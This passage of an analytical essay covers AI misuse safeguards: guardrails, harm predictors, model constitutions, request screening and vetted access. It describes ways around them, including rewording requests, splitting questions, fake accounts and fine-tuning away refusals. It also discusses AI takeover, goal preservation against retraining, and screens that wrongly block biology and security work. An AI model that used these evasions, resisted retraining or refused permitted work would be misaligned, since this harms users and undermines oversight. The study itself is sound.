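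That would be strong evidence against the labour objection if the score measured damage. But Guru and colleagues based it on who the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts together so that a user with clear intent and working malware would score highly even without a known victim. Someone using the chat window could therefore score as high as someone using Claude Code without having done any of the work of an attack. Also, 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which leaves at most about 170 others to compare them with.

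Another of their findings is more consistent with the objection. The users with the highest risk scores asked for help with hands-on work inside a network they had already entered. The 54 who used AI to move between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of that gap follows from how Guru and colleagues defined risk, but it suggests that the danger grows as AI takes over later stages of an attack. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

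More AI systems now carry out tasks themselves instead of leaving them to people. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined about 177,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to other software. The share of use that went to tools that let an agent change something, such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't measure how often agents called the tools, and most of the tools are for writing software. Still, a system that acts only when asked can use such a tool to do the requester's computer work instead of only describing how to do it.

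The labour objection has held up best for physical work, which protects against beginners more than against specialists. Neither group will always have to do that work by hand. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI systems connected to tools that automate laboratory work. If the poisoner's employer connected the chemistry system to a robotic laboratory, she would only have to request the product, collect it and put it in the coffee.

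## Whether an AI without goals of its own can refuse a harmful request

Once a robotic laboratory does the chemistry, the remaining work is too easy to stop the poisoner from harming her colleague, so the system itself would have to refuse her request. But people value a request-only system for doing what they ask, and the more closely it follows their requests, the more its effects depend on what they want.

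According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what a person can achieve with AI depends on her own abilities, the AI's abilities, and the outside resources the AI can reach. Harm can result even if the AI always does what she wants. Suppose a new version of the chemistry system completes 90% of the requests it receives, up from 60%. With the earlier figures of a billion requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, honest users would get about 300 million more successes a day and malicious users would get 300 more. Successes rise by half in both groups because the improvement applies equally to both.

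### Friederich and Yum on obedient AI

An AI is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment is the usual remedy for the danger that an AI will pursue its own aims, but some philosophers have worried that it could also help people with bad aims.

In *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023), Simon Friederich claimed that a completely aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do virtually all intellectual work, "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung). He concluded that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such a system might have far more power than any existing technology gives. His argument applies even without an accident or technical failure, as long as the operator wants something harmful.

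Friederich was concerned with the people who control an AGI. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) considered everyone who might build a harmful AI if building one became easier. He criticized a proposal to make AI safer with language agents, programs that use a language model to think and that store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in text files.

The proposal addresses a real difficulty. Researchers once wanted an artificial agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The agent flipped the brick over. A language agent could take the instruction in plain words, and people could read its plan before it touched anything. Yum accepted that this would help, and argued as follows:

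1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with what people intend.
2. They therefore make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. More people will then build harmful AI, probably enough to make language agents do more harm than good.

The second step is hard to reject, because some people's intentions are harmful. The argument depends mostly on the third. Yum pointed to the strong incentives of armies, governments and criminals, and gave three reasons to expect the harm to outweigh the benefits. Some harms, such as an engineered disease that ends humanity, are permanent, while no benefit is. Honest projects also have to wait for regulators, and causing damage is generally easier than sustaining an improvement. He called these reasons speculative. They would count against almost any powerful general technology, so the conclusion depends on how likely the permanent harms are,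 which Yum didn't estimate.

Yum was more persuasive in reply to the objection that misaligned AI is dangerous enough already. Misaligned systems fail in all sorts of ways, many of them harmless. For example, one program that was supposed to write Christmas carols produced nonsense. But an AI that faithfully pursues a destructive aim almost always does damage. Yum also noted that readable plans would reassure malicious users. A group that wanted to build a biological weapon with AI might hold back for fear of the AI's mistakes, but would worry less if it could read the agent's reasoning.

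### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combine this worry with the older one about AI that escapes human control. An AGI cleverer than humans may take power from humanity if it is misaligned. If it is aligned, some of the people who control it may use it to take power from everyone else.

The argument that AI could take over relies on the earlier point that power and resources help with nearly any goal. One objection is that extreme power may help little more than moderate power and would take far more effort to get. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AGI could get it easily. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which always leave a use for more resources, unlike a goal such as "have fun tonight", which is complete by morning.

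Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits, each triggered by particular situations, instead of a single-minded planner. One reply is that planning is so useful that a general system would probably learn it, and that the habits themselves could include seeking power if this had been rewarded in training. The reply claims only that the takeover argument should be taken seriously.

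They restate Friederich's argument about the danger of misuse in terms of a group A, the people whose goals the AGI serves. Any member of A may be able to use the AGI for their own benefit, and the AGI gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside A. For example, A could be a government, which would leave out its citizens, or the poisoner, which would leave out her colleague.

One way out of the dilemma is for A to include every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally. Alignment with A then no longer implies that the AGI will disregard anyone. Since A now includes the poisoner's colleague, the AGI has to weigh his life against her wish to end it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the dilemma isn't a logical necessity. However, such an AGI escapes the dilemma because it sometimes disobeys the person giving the orders, so it is aligned with humanity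 but not with the poisoner.

They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AGI's goals stay fixed, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals follow people's changing wishes. Suppose a politician uses an AGI to win an election in spring, and by autumn wants to jail the opposition. Under static alignment, the AGI still has the spring goals, so he can't rely on it for the autumn plan. Under dynamic alignment, its goals change with his, which makes it more useful for long, elaborate misuse. But people with decent aims also change their minds, and a statically aligned AGI that keeps pursuing last year's aims is misaligned.

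Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans reliably. It might also follow instructions well enough for one catastrophic act of misuse but still be untrustworthy over the long run.

### Who gains from current training methods

The argument so far leaves open whether real alignment work makes misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential techniques plausibly make it easier, and they look at how those techniques work.

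In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with a language model that judges answers against written principles. In representation engineering, researchers look for the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with a trait such as honesty, and strengthen it.

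Each method can also push a model the other way. Judges can reward cruelty, the written principles can be vicious, and a researcher can weaken the pattern for honesty. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". How much a technique adds to the risk depends on who can use it:

| Method | Access it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Wording a request so that the model's safeguards fail | Ordinary use |
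| Further training on chosen feedback | A service that lets customers retrain the model, or a copy of it |
| Representation engineering | The model's internal activity, which only its developer has unless the model is public or stolen |

Companies train their models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, which can lead the models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat harmlessness training as offsetting a risk that helpfulness training creates. A model that nobody had trained to be useful would be much less dangerous. The safeguard is also fairly weak, since users can get around it by exploiting conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a small amount of further training can remove it.

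They describe their conclusion as speculative and don't recommend abandoning alignment, whose benefits may outweigh the misuse it enables. They see more promise in work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs without giving anyone a new way to steer the model.

### What carries over to systems without goals

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AGI that pursues goals. If a tool really has no goals, the takeover half of the dilemma mostly disappears. The misuse half remains, but if the tool only displays answers, its user still has to act on them, so it doesn't bring her as close to having a dictator's power.

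A request-only tool is in one respect worse placed than their AGI to refuse a harmful request, because it takes its goal from each new request. This makes it an extreme case of dynamic alignment, in which group A contains one person and changes with every request. In Karnofsky's program, the requester supplies the quantity to be maximised and no other line gives any weight to the colleague's life, so a designer who wants that life to count has to add something to the program.

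Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI with a lasting goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, since it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. An AGI that isn't an agent can't resist intentionally, which removes one obstacle for a malicious user. They suggest that lowering a system's agency may therefore reduce the risk of misalignment while raising the risk of misuse. They limit the point to AGI; today's agents are especially vulnerable to misuse because they offer more places to attack.

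### Refusing and resisting

An AI without goals of its own can refuse a harmful request in the same way that a vending machine rejects a foreign coin. The machine tests each coin and returns those that fail. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that an oracle might decline to answer if it predicted that answering would lead to disaster.

Resisting takes more than refusing a single request. A guard who turns a thief away from the front door may also check the back door and warn the next shift. The vending machine will test the same coin afresh a thousand times. If the chemistry system refuses 99% of the poisoner's attempts, a hundred independent rewordings give her a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as for the hundred malicious users in the earlier example. The operator can add a memory of refusals, but then the operator is doing the resisting.

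Someone also wrote the test. A system with no goals of its own can refuse only on behalf of a person who has goals, and the designs below differ mainly in how that person's goals get into the system.

### Fixed rules

The simplest design is a list of forbidden outputs. Karnofsky's program could skip every synthesis of a listed poison before it began scoring. Outsiders can read such a list, and a requester cannot change it by argument. But it blocks only the outputs its writers thought to include.

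*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous computer program without also blocking some safe ones. It defines a guardrail as a machine that looks at each program and its input and decides whether the computer may run it. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks nothing else. If a guardrail were both, anyone could find out whether a program was dangerous by checking whether the guardrail blocked it. But no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program, whatever the dangerous behaviour is, provided that some programs show it and others don't.

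A finite blacklist does worse because it can't even block every dangerous program. There are infinitely many, so some are always missing from the list. For example, an attacker could take a listed program and add a line that does nothing.

The proof does not show how often a guardrail will be wrong. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound, and one that wrongly blocks a single harmless program in a billion would be excellent. The proof is also about programs, while the poisoner wants a chemical, but she presents a similar choice. A short list of banned chemicals would miss poisons nobody has thought of, and a rule broad enough to catch them, such as "nothing toxic", would stop the drug company's work, because nearly every medicine is toxic at some dose.

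### A predictor that withholds answers

Instead of listing dangerous answers, designers can have the system estimate how much harm each answer would do. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI in this way, as a guardrail that checks what another AI is about to say or do:

1. The guardrail works out the plausible interpretations of a safety instruction such as "do no harm".
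2. It estimates the probability that the proposed output violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, it blocks the output.

Scientist AI can also check its own answers. One copy answers the question, and a second copy estimates how likely it is that showing people the answer would cause harm. The second copy only makes this estimate, without altering the answer or having a goal of protecting anyone. If the estimate is high, the surrounding software withholds the answer.

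Suppose an honest chemist asks the system to plan a test of a painkiller on mice. On one plausible reading, "do no harm" covers mice, so a guardrail that follows the strictest plausible reading would block the plan. Interpreting harm this cautiously protects people against a careless instruction, but it also leads the system to refuse some honest requests.

The poisoner might try to get around a guardrail by asking how to make the compound in a world where it is harmless to humans. Probabilities that depend on an impossible premise can take any value, so the guardrail could assign almost any probability of harm in that world. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premise is contradictory or extremely improbable. This rule might also block questions from chemists who reason from idealised assumptions.

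The 2026 version, also by Bengio and colleagues, compares two futures. Designers choose a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it releases nothing. The guardrail then takes the difference in log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

rise = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if nothing is released

If the rise reaches a threshold α, the system gives no prediction. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds of the harm by about 2.7. The examples below use made-up probabilities and a threshold of 1, with a suitable harmful event for each answer:

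| Answer | Probability of the harm if withheld | Probability if released | Rise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe for a poison | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | Withheld |
| Recipe for a painkiller | 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 0.1 | Released |
| Advice that makes a very rare accident less rare | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 2.3 | Withheld |
| Sales script that helps ordinary fraud | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | Released |

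The guardrail handles the poison and the painkiller well. But it blocks advice that raises the chance of an accident by about one in 100 million, and allows a script that raises the chance of a fraud by ten percentage points. This happens because it measures the relative rise in risk, which suits catastrophes that are normally very unlikely. Designers who cared about common harms would need a lower threshold or a different measure.

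Someone therefore has to choose both the harmful event and the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say these are questions of value for people to settle. They add that writing a definition of harm that a powerful system couldn't exploit might amount to solving the alignment problem. They think their design doesn't need such a definition, because nobody trains the Predictor to pursue or avoid the event, and their definition of harm affects only the guardrail.

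A poisoner, however, can search for gaps in the definition herself. She can also split her question into twenty parts, as before. If the threshold is a 0.5 rise in the log-odds of the harm and each answer raises them by 0.4, the twenty answers together could multiply the odds by about 3,000 without the guardrail withholding any of them. Bengio and colleagues discuss a total risk budget that each release would use part of, but leave the details to future work. The budget would have to cover all of the poisoner's accounts, or she could get a new one by opening another account.

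The guardrail also rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. If a doctor asks for the antidote to a poison that a patient has just swallowed, withholding the answer may kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

The prediction also depends on what the system knows about the requester. If a toxicologist and the poisoner type the same words and the system knows nothing else about them, both get the same estimate and the same result. The software can add context, such as earlier questions or a job title, but the Predictor can't check whether the title is real.

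### A model with values of its own

The third design gives the model its own preferences about what happens. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document that describes the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models and that it uses to train them. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The Decoder describes the new one as a shift from rules to values. Anthropic argues that a model can act well in unforeseen situations only if it understands why a behaviour matters.

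Anthropic says in its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, that its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It sets a few hard constraints, including one against giving significant help to a biological weapons attack, and leaves everything else to Claude's judgement. A model that used that judgement well might notice the poisoner's bitter remarks about her colleague and decline her question, even though no rule covers it. It might also answer the toxicologist who explained her work, although the poisoner could copy the explanation.

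Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the constitution's guidance that Claude should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude needn't give its reasons, but it shouldn't secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Secretly giving the poisoner a useless recipe would protect her colleague, but a model with that habit would also deceive honest chemists it had misjudged. People feared that kind of deception from an oracle with its own agenda.

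A passage quoted in the review *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* concerns Claude's obedience to Anthropic. According to the passage, if Claude always submitted to Anthropic's control, its good behaviour would depend on Anthropic being good and on that control working. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because Claude has good values, not merely because Anthropic approves. This answers Friederich, whose completely aligned AGI is only as good as its operators.

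The drawback is that values that persist between requests are close to the standing goals that request-only design was meant to avoid. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion of the document on the forum LessWrong, reports that several acquaintances preferred what they saw as OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders. They thought a model with long-term goals could more easily decide to subvert human control for the greater good, a motive that a model that only follows instructions would lack.

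Anthropic responds that Claude should generally put being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, ahead of its other ethical judgements. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. The reviewer who quoted the passage on obedience found it hard to tell whether a model that followed the constitution would accept enough correction. It is also uncertain whether training reliably produces the ranking the document describes.

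Suppose that requiring a human start has already removed the harm from runs that nobody requested. In the first of the two made-up profiles given earlier, unwanted conduct and misuse then account for 20 units of harm each. If having its own values led the model to prevent half the misuse, that would remove 10 units of harm, and a 50% rise in unwanted conduct would cancel the gain. In the second profile, with 30 units of unwanted conduct and 60 of misuse, unwanted conduct would have to double to cancel the gain. So the case for giving a model its own values is stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse.

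### Chains of command

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. A user's order to help with a poisoning conflicts with a rule that the user has no authority to change, so a model following the Model Spec should refuse it. The September 2025 version also told models not to adopt goals, such as preserving themselves or enforcing morality, beyond those their instructions imply.

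As written, this is closer than the constitution to a system without goals. The model refuses because someone with more authority has told it to, so the design combines fixed rules with a ranking of the people who may set them. The model still needs a good deal of judgement, since most rules need interpreting, and the two companies' models may differ less in practice than their documents suggest.

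The ranking protects the colleague from a malicious user, protects him less from a malicious developer, who has wider permissions, and doesn't protect him from a malicious person at the top of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which lets legitimate authorities correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It treats building an agent that accepts legitimate correction and still refuses misuse as an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is that the agent has to know which authorities are legitimate.

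The designs differ most when the order comes from the operator:

| Who asks, and for what | List of forbidden poisons | Harm predictor | Model with values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The poisoner asks for a poison on the list | Refuses | Refuses if the estimated rise is large enough | Probably refuses |
| The poisoner asks for a poison that nobody has listed | Answers | Refuses if it predicts the danger | Refuses if it recognises the danger |
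| A toxicologist asks for a poison on the list | Refuses | Treats her like the poisoner unless it knows more about her | May answer if it believes her |
| The operator orders the safeguard off | Answers everything | Answers everything | May object until the operator retrains it |

A malicious operator can do more damage by redefining the harm a safeguard prevents than by switching the safeguard off. If he defines the harmful event as "citizens learn about the protests", the predictor will withhold every answer likely to bring that about. *Position* (2026) warns alignment researchers that they are unintentionally building tools for censors, and argues that their methods work for any purpose. The same mechanisms that stop a model from spreading hate speech could make it a censorship tool if a malicious person chose its values.

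Of the three, only a model with values of its own could object to such an operator, and he could end its objection by training it on a different constitution. To keep objecting, it would have to resist retraining. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that an AI's tendency to preserve its goals, which researchers usually count as a danger, might make some kinds of misuse harder. They propose research into whether goal preservation could do this without much increasing the risk of a takeover. For now, developers decide which models get which values. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company has some models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the document.

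## Checks on who is asking and what is asked

A system that evaluates only the text of a request has to treat a toxicologist and a poisoner alike when they type the same question. The company that runs the system can also check who the requester is, review the account's earlier requests, require a colleague to approve the request, or keep a record that the police could use later.

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would have the developer first test whether a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that can't help anyone make a poison needs no safeguards against people who want to make one. If the model has the ability, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Deleting the ability would be safer, but researchers haven't found a dependable way to do that, and it might interfere with legitimate uses. The developer also monitors for people trying to reach the dangerous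 ability, limits access to vetted people and purposes, and secures the model's weights against theft. Defenders can also use AI to make attacks less damaging, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

Most of these measures apply when someone makes a request. Requiring a human to start the system helps them a little, because every run then begins with an account and a piece of text that the operator can examine before anything else happens. But the operator has to build those checks separately.

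### Screening a billion requests a day

The system in the earlier example receives a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. If a screen catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, it catches 950 malicious requests and misses 50. It also flags about a million honest requests, so only about one flagged request in 1,050 is malicious.

A flag multiplies the odds of malice by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, which makes this a strong test by the standard of Bayes' rule, but the odds start at only 1 to 999,999. Catching every malicious request would add 50 true flags without removing any of the million false ones. For half of the flags to be true, the screen would have to flag only about one honest request in a million.

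The harm from false flags depends on how the operator responds. If people spent a minute reading each flagged request, the operator would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day. Reporting every flagged user to the police would be far worse. The million false flags come from nearly a million people and the 950 true ones from only 100, so the police would receive almost 10,000 innocent names for each guilty one. Declining flagged requests would do much less harm. An honest user who makes ten requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every hundred days.

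Operators can screen requests with less computing power by doing it in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a screen for harmful computer activity that starts with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The probe checks all traffic and flags conversations related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and whether they are blocked depends on both results.

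In a made-up example, the probe forwards 98% of malicious requests and 2% of honest ones to the second model, which blocks 97% of the malicious requests it receives and 5% of the honest ones. Together they block 95% of malicious requests and 0.1% of honest ones, the same as the single screen above, but the expensive second model processes about 20 million requests a day instead of a billion.

A screen with an average false-flag rate of 0.1% can still burden some users far more than others. If a million of the billion requests concern poisons, and all 1,000 malicious requests are among them, the screen could flag every honest question about poisons and still have a false-flag rate of 0.1%. Toxicologists could not use the system for their work, although most users would never notice the screen.

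In practice, screens on AI models block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many network defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic's system card says the screens on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses because the company chose a wide safety margin while it works on accuracy. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the screens on its successor, Fable 5.2, still block most biology research.

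The companies have been reducing these blocks. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks could mean that the screen had become more accurate or more lenient, and telling which requires knowing the share of malicious requests it still catches. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but that is the company's own assessment.

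### Judging accounts instead of single requests

The operator can do much better by counting flags per account. Each of the 100 malicious users makes ten harmful requests a day, so the screen flags each of them nine or ten times. An honest user also makes ten requests a day and gets a flag about once in a hundred days. If flags on honest requests occur independently, a rule that acts on an account after a certain number of flags in one day gives these results:

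| Flags needed in a day | Honest accounts affected | Malicious accounts affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 996,000 | 100 |
| 2 | about 4,500 | 100 |
| 3 | about 12 | 100 |

The rule works without making the screen more accurate. The screen rarely flags an honest user by mistake, and almost never does so three times in one day, whereas malicious users keep asking.

It also makes persistence less effective. Suppose the screen blocks what it flags, and the poisoner tries ten rewordings that each have a 5% chance of getting through. If the operator keeps no record of earlier attempts, she has a 40% chance of at least one success. If the operator closes her account at the third flag, she has only three attempts to get one through, and her chance falls to about 14%.

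The assumption of independence underestimates how many honest users would be flagged, because a toxicologist has good reason to ask about poisons all day. If 10,000 honest toxicologists each had a 30% chance of a flag on every request, about 6,200 of them would collect three or more in a day. The three-flag rule would then affect those accounts as well as the 100 malicious ones.

A milder response reduces the damage to honest users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model refuses a broader range of risky computer-security requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and the monitoring of those accounts takes in more context. If a similar system misjudged a toxicologist, she would lose some answers but keep her account. OpenAI also worked on safeguards that analyze several conversations together, which should help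 against a poisoner who spreads her twenty innocent-looking questions over a week.

Counting flags by account fails when the malicious person has many accounts. If the poisoner made each of her ten attempts from a new account, no account would reach three flags and her chance would return to 40%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes people who often use thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

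In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Rescorla (2026) summarises Anthropic's reports that Chinese laboratories hid the origin of their distillation requests and mixed them with innocuous ones. One laboratory, Moonshot AI, had more than three million exchanges with Claude. Rescorla notes that OpenAI was reportedly serving over two billion queries a day in 2025, and he doubts that anyone could exclude all such copying from traffic of that size. A poisoner needs far fewer requests than a distiller, so she is easier to miss.

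### Vetted access

Identity checks make it harder to open a second account. They also provide evidence about the user that the wording of a request can't. If 999 toxicologists and one poisoner type the same question, an employer's letter, a professional licence or a signed contract can identify some of the toxicologists.

OpenAI gives vetted people wider access to its models for computer security through a programme called Daybreak. A defender who tests whether a flaw is dangerous may do exactly what an attacker would do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with safeguards suited to defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including work on how to exploit flaws. OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account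 security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, in which customers vouch for what they are doing.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete a set of advanced requests, such as ones about getting past login checks:

| Who asks, and which model answers | Share of requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary user, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
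| Daybreak Red customer, GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The requests are the same in every row, so nearly all of the difference comes from who is asking and which model OpenAI therefore lets them use. Joining Daybreak Blue barely changes the result because it removes the screens around the model, but the model still refuses these particular requests.

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited Astra's most advanced security abilities to a group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

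OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate problems in its safeguards for Astra. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To limit misalignment, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions.

Checks on users and requests can change what a person gets from an AI system even when the underlying model is the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights, and a person starts a run of either in the same way. Anyone can use Fable. When its screens block a request, an older model usually answers instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for computer security and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic found that this makes Fable's performance on security tasks nearly identical to that of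 Opus 4.8. Mythos has looser screens in those two fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

At first, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some organisations in the United States. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its programme for vetting life scientists. In November, Anthropic kept the same division, offering Fable to everybody and Mythos to organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

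A vetted group can still include malicious people, and as the earlier table of group sizes showed, the risk grows quickly if dangerous people seek out the group. Vetting also makes an account worth stealing. From September 2026, OpenAI required every individual account in Daybreak to use a hardware security key. W3C's test of user presence concerns this kind of device, which here protects an account whose owner OpenAI has already checked. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers in November, and requests sent to it by customers' software must come from approved networks by default.

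A vetted person can also misuse a genuine account. A professional tester may be who he says he is and still claim falsely that a hospital has hired him to break into its network. The company has checked him, but it hasn't asked the hospital. Leaving the model to judge his claim is risky, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorisation. This should work best where the software has a record of what the target has agreed to, such as a list of machines supplied by the hospital.

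Another option is to limit the task instead of the group of users. Businesses that Anthropic hasn't vetted for Mythos can still benefit from it through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. The chemistry system could similarly let any chemist check whether a compound is toxic, but let only the toxicology group ask how to make a toxic one.

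### A second person and a record

Banks and laboratories have long required two people for certain decisions. For the chemistry system, a similar rule might require a second chemist to approve any run on a listed poison. The first chemist's request is no evidence of her motive, but the second chemist's approval is, because he could have refused. If colleagues would approve 99% of honest requests and 30% of malicious ones, approval cuts the odds that a request is malicious to about three-tenths of what they were.

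The 30% figure would be optimistic in many offices, because the approver might be busy, trust a friend, or not understand a five-hundred-step synthesis. The poisoner can also choose which colleague to ask, unless the system assigns one. Approval takes time too, so it suits a drug company that asks about listed poisons three times a day much better than a public service with a million flagged requests.

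Who gives the approval matters most. When Astra's monitor flags an action that the user may not have authorised, it may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. This is a sensible protection against misalignment, because an honest user will stop an agent that is acting against their wishes. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, because a user who told the agent to break into a hospital will approve the action. Someone other than the user has to review it.

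An operator who keeps each request together with a verified identity can help the police find the poisoner after her colleague is dead. If she expects that, she may never ask. Deterring half of the 100 malicious users would reduce the chance of at least one success from 63% to 39%, as before. Deterrence would not stop the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom he assumed nobody could deter, or a thief who uses someone else's account. Investigators can also use the records before any crime takes place, to recognise a person who returns under a new name.

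Records have to last long enough to be useful. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring by default. If the poisoner asked her question in March and used the answer in May, the record might no longer exist unless someone had flagged it at the time. Keeping records for a year would preserve more evidence, but it would also preserve everyone else's medical questions and private worries. Rescorla points out that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*, so people who have done nothing wrong have reason to care how long their conversations are kept.

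Anthropic plans a compromise in which the records stay in storage that the business customer controls. Automated checks would look for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. This works well if the poisoner is one employee among many at an honest drug company. If the company itself is malicious, the people reviewing flagged requests may be the ones who approved them, leaving only the automated checks to catch the misuse.

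### Whether anyone can stop a sophisticated user

Rescorla's July 2026 working draft for policymakers concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. The first part of his argument concerns models that run on a company's own computers. The harmful material people want is much like what the model produces for legitimate purposes, requests come in unlimited forms, and the same model can respond differently to the same words. Safeguards are therefore only modestly effective, and users find new ways around each improvement.

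Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards from their own copy with little loss of ability, and altered versions are already widely available. Developers can't take back a model after releasing it, so a safeguard that holds today may fail later when somebody finds a better way to remove it. Rescorla thinks safeguards can at best force attackers to use open models, supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker results. He concludes that society should concentrate on limiting the later effects of misuse, such as fraud and break-ins.

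Anthropic's evidence on the first part is more encouraging than Rescorla's account. The company tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and paid outsiders to attack them. It reported no evidence of a critical weakness and described getting past the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". But the tests ran for a limited period, and a determined attacker has longer. Shah and colleagues try to compensate by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings. They acknowledge that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the overall risk from this.

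Even if Rescorla is right, safeguards could be worth a great deal, because most malicious people may not be sophisticated. The value depends on who would do the damage. Say that ten of the 100 malicious users are sophisticated and that safeguards stop only the other 90:

| Chance of success without safeguards | At least one success without safeguards | At least one success with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
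| 1% for everyone | 63% | 10% |
| 8% for each sophisticated user, 0.2% for each of the others | 64% | 57% |

The average person has about a 1% chance in both rows. Stopping unskilled people removes most of the risk if skill hardly matters, but very little if skilled people do most of the harm. The first row is surely closer for images like those Grok made, since a user only had to type a sentence. The second row fits a ballistic missile. Computer crime may be moving towards the first row as AI does more of the skilled work, which strengthens the case for safeguards on the newest models.

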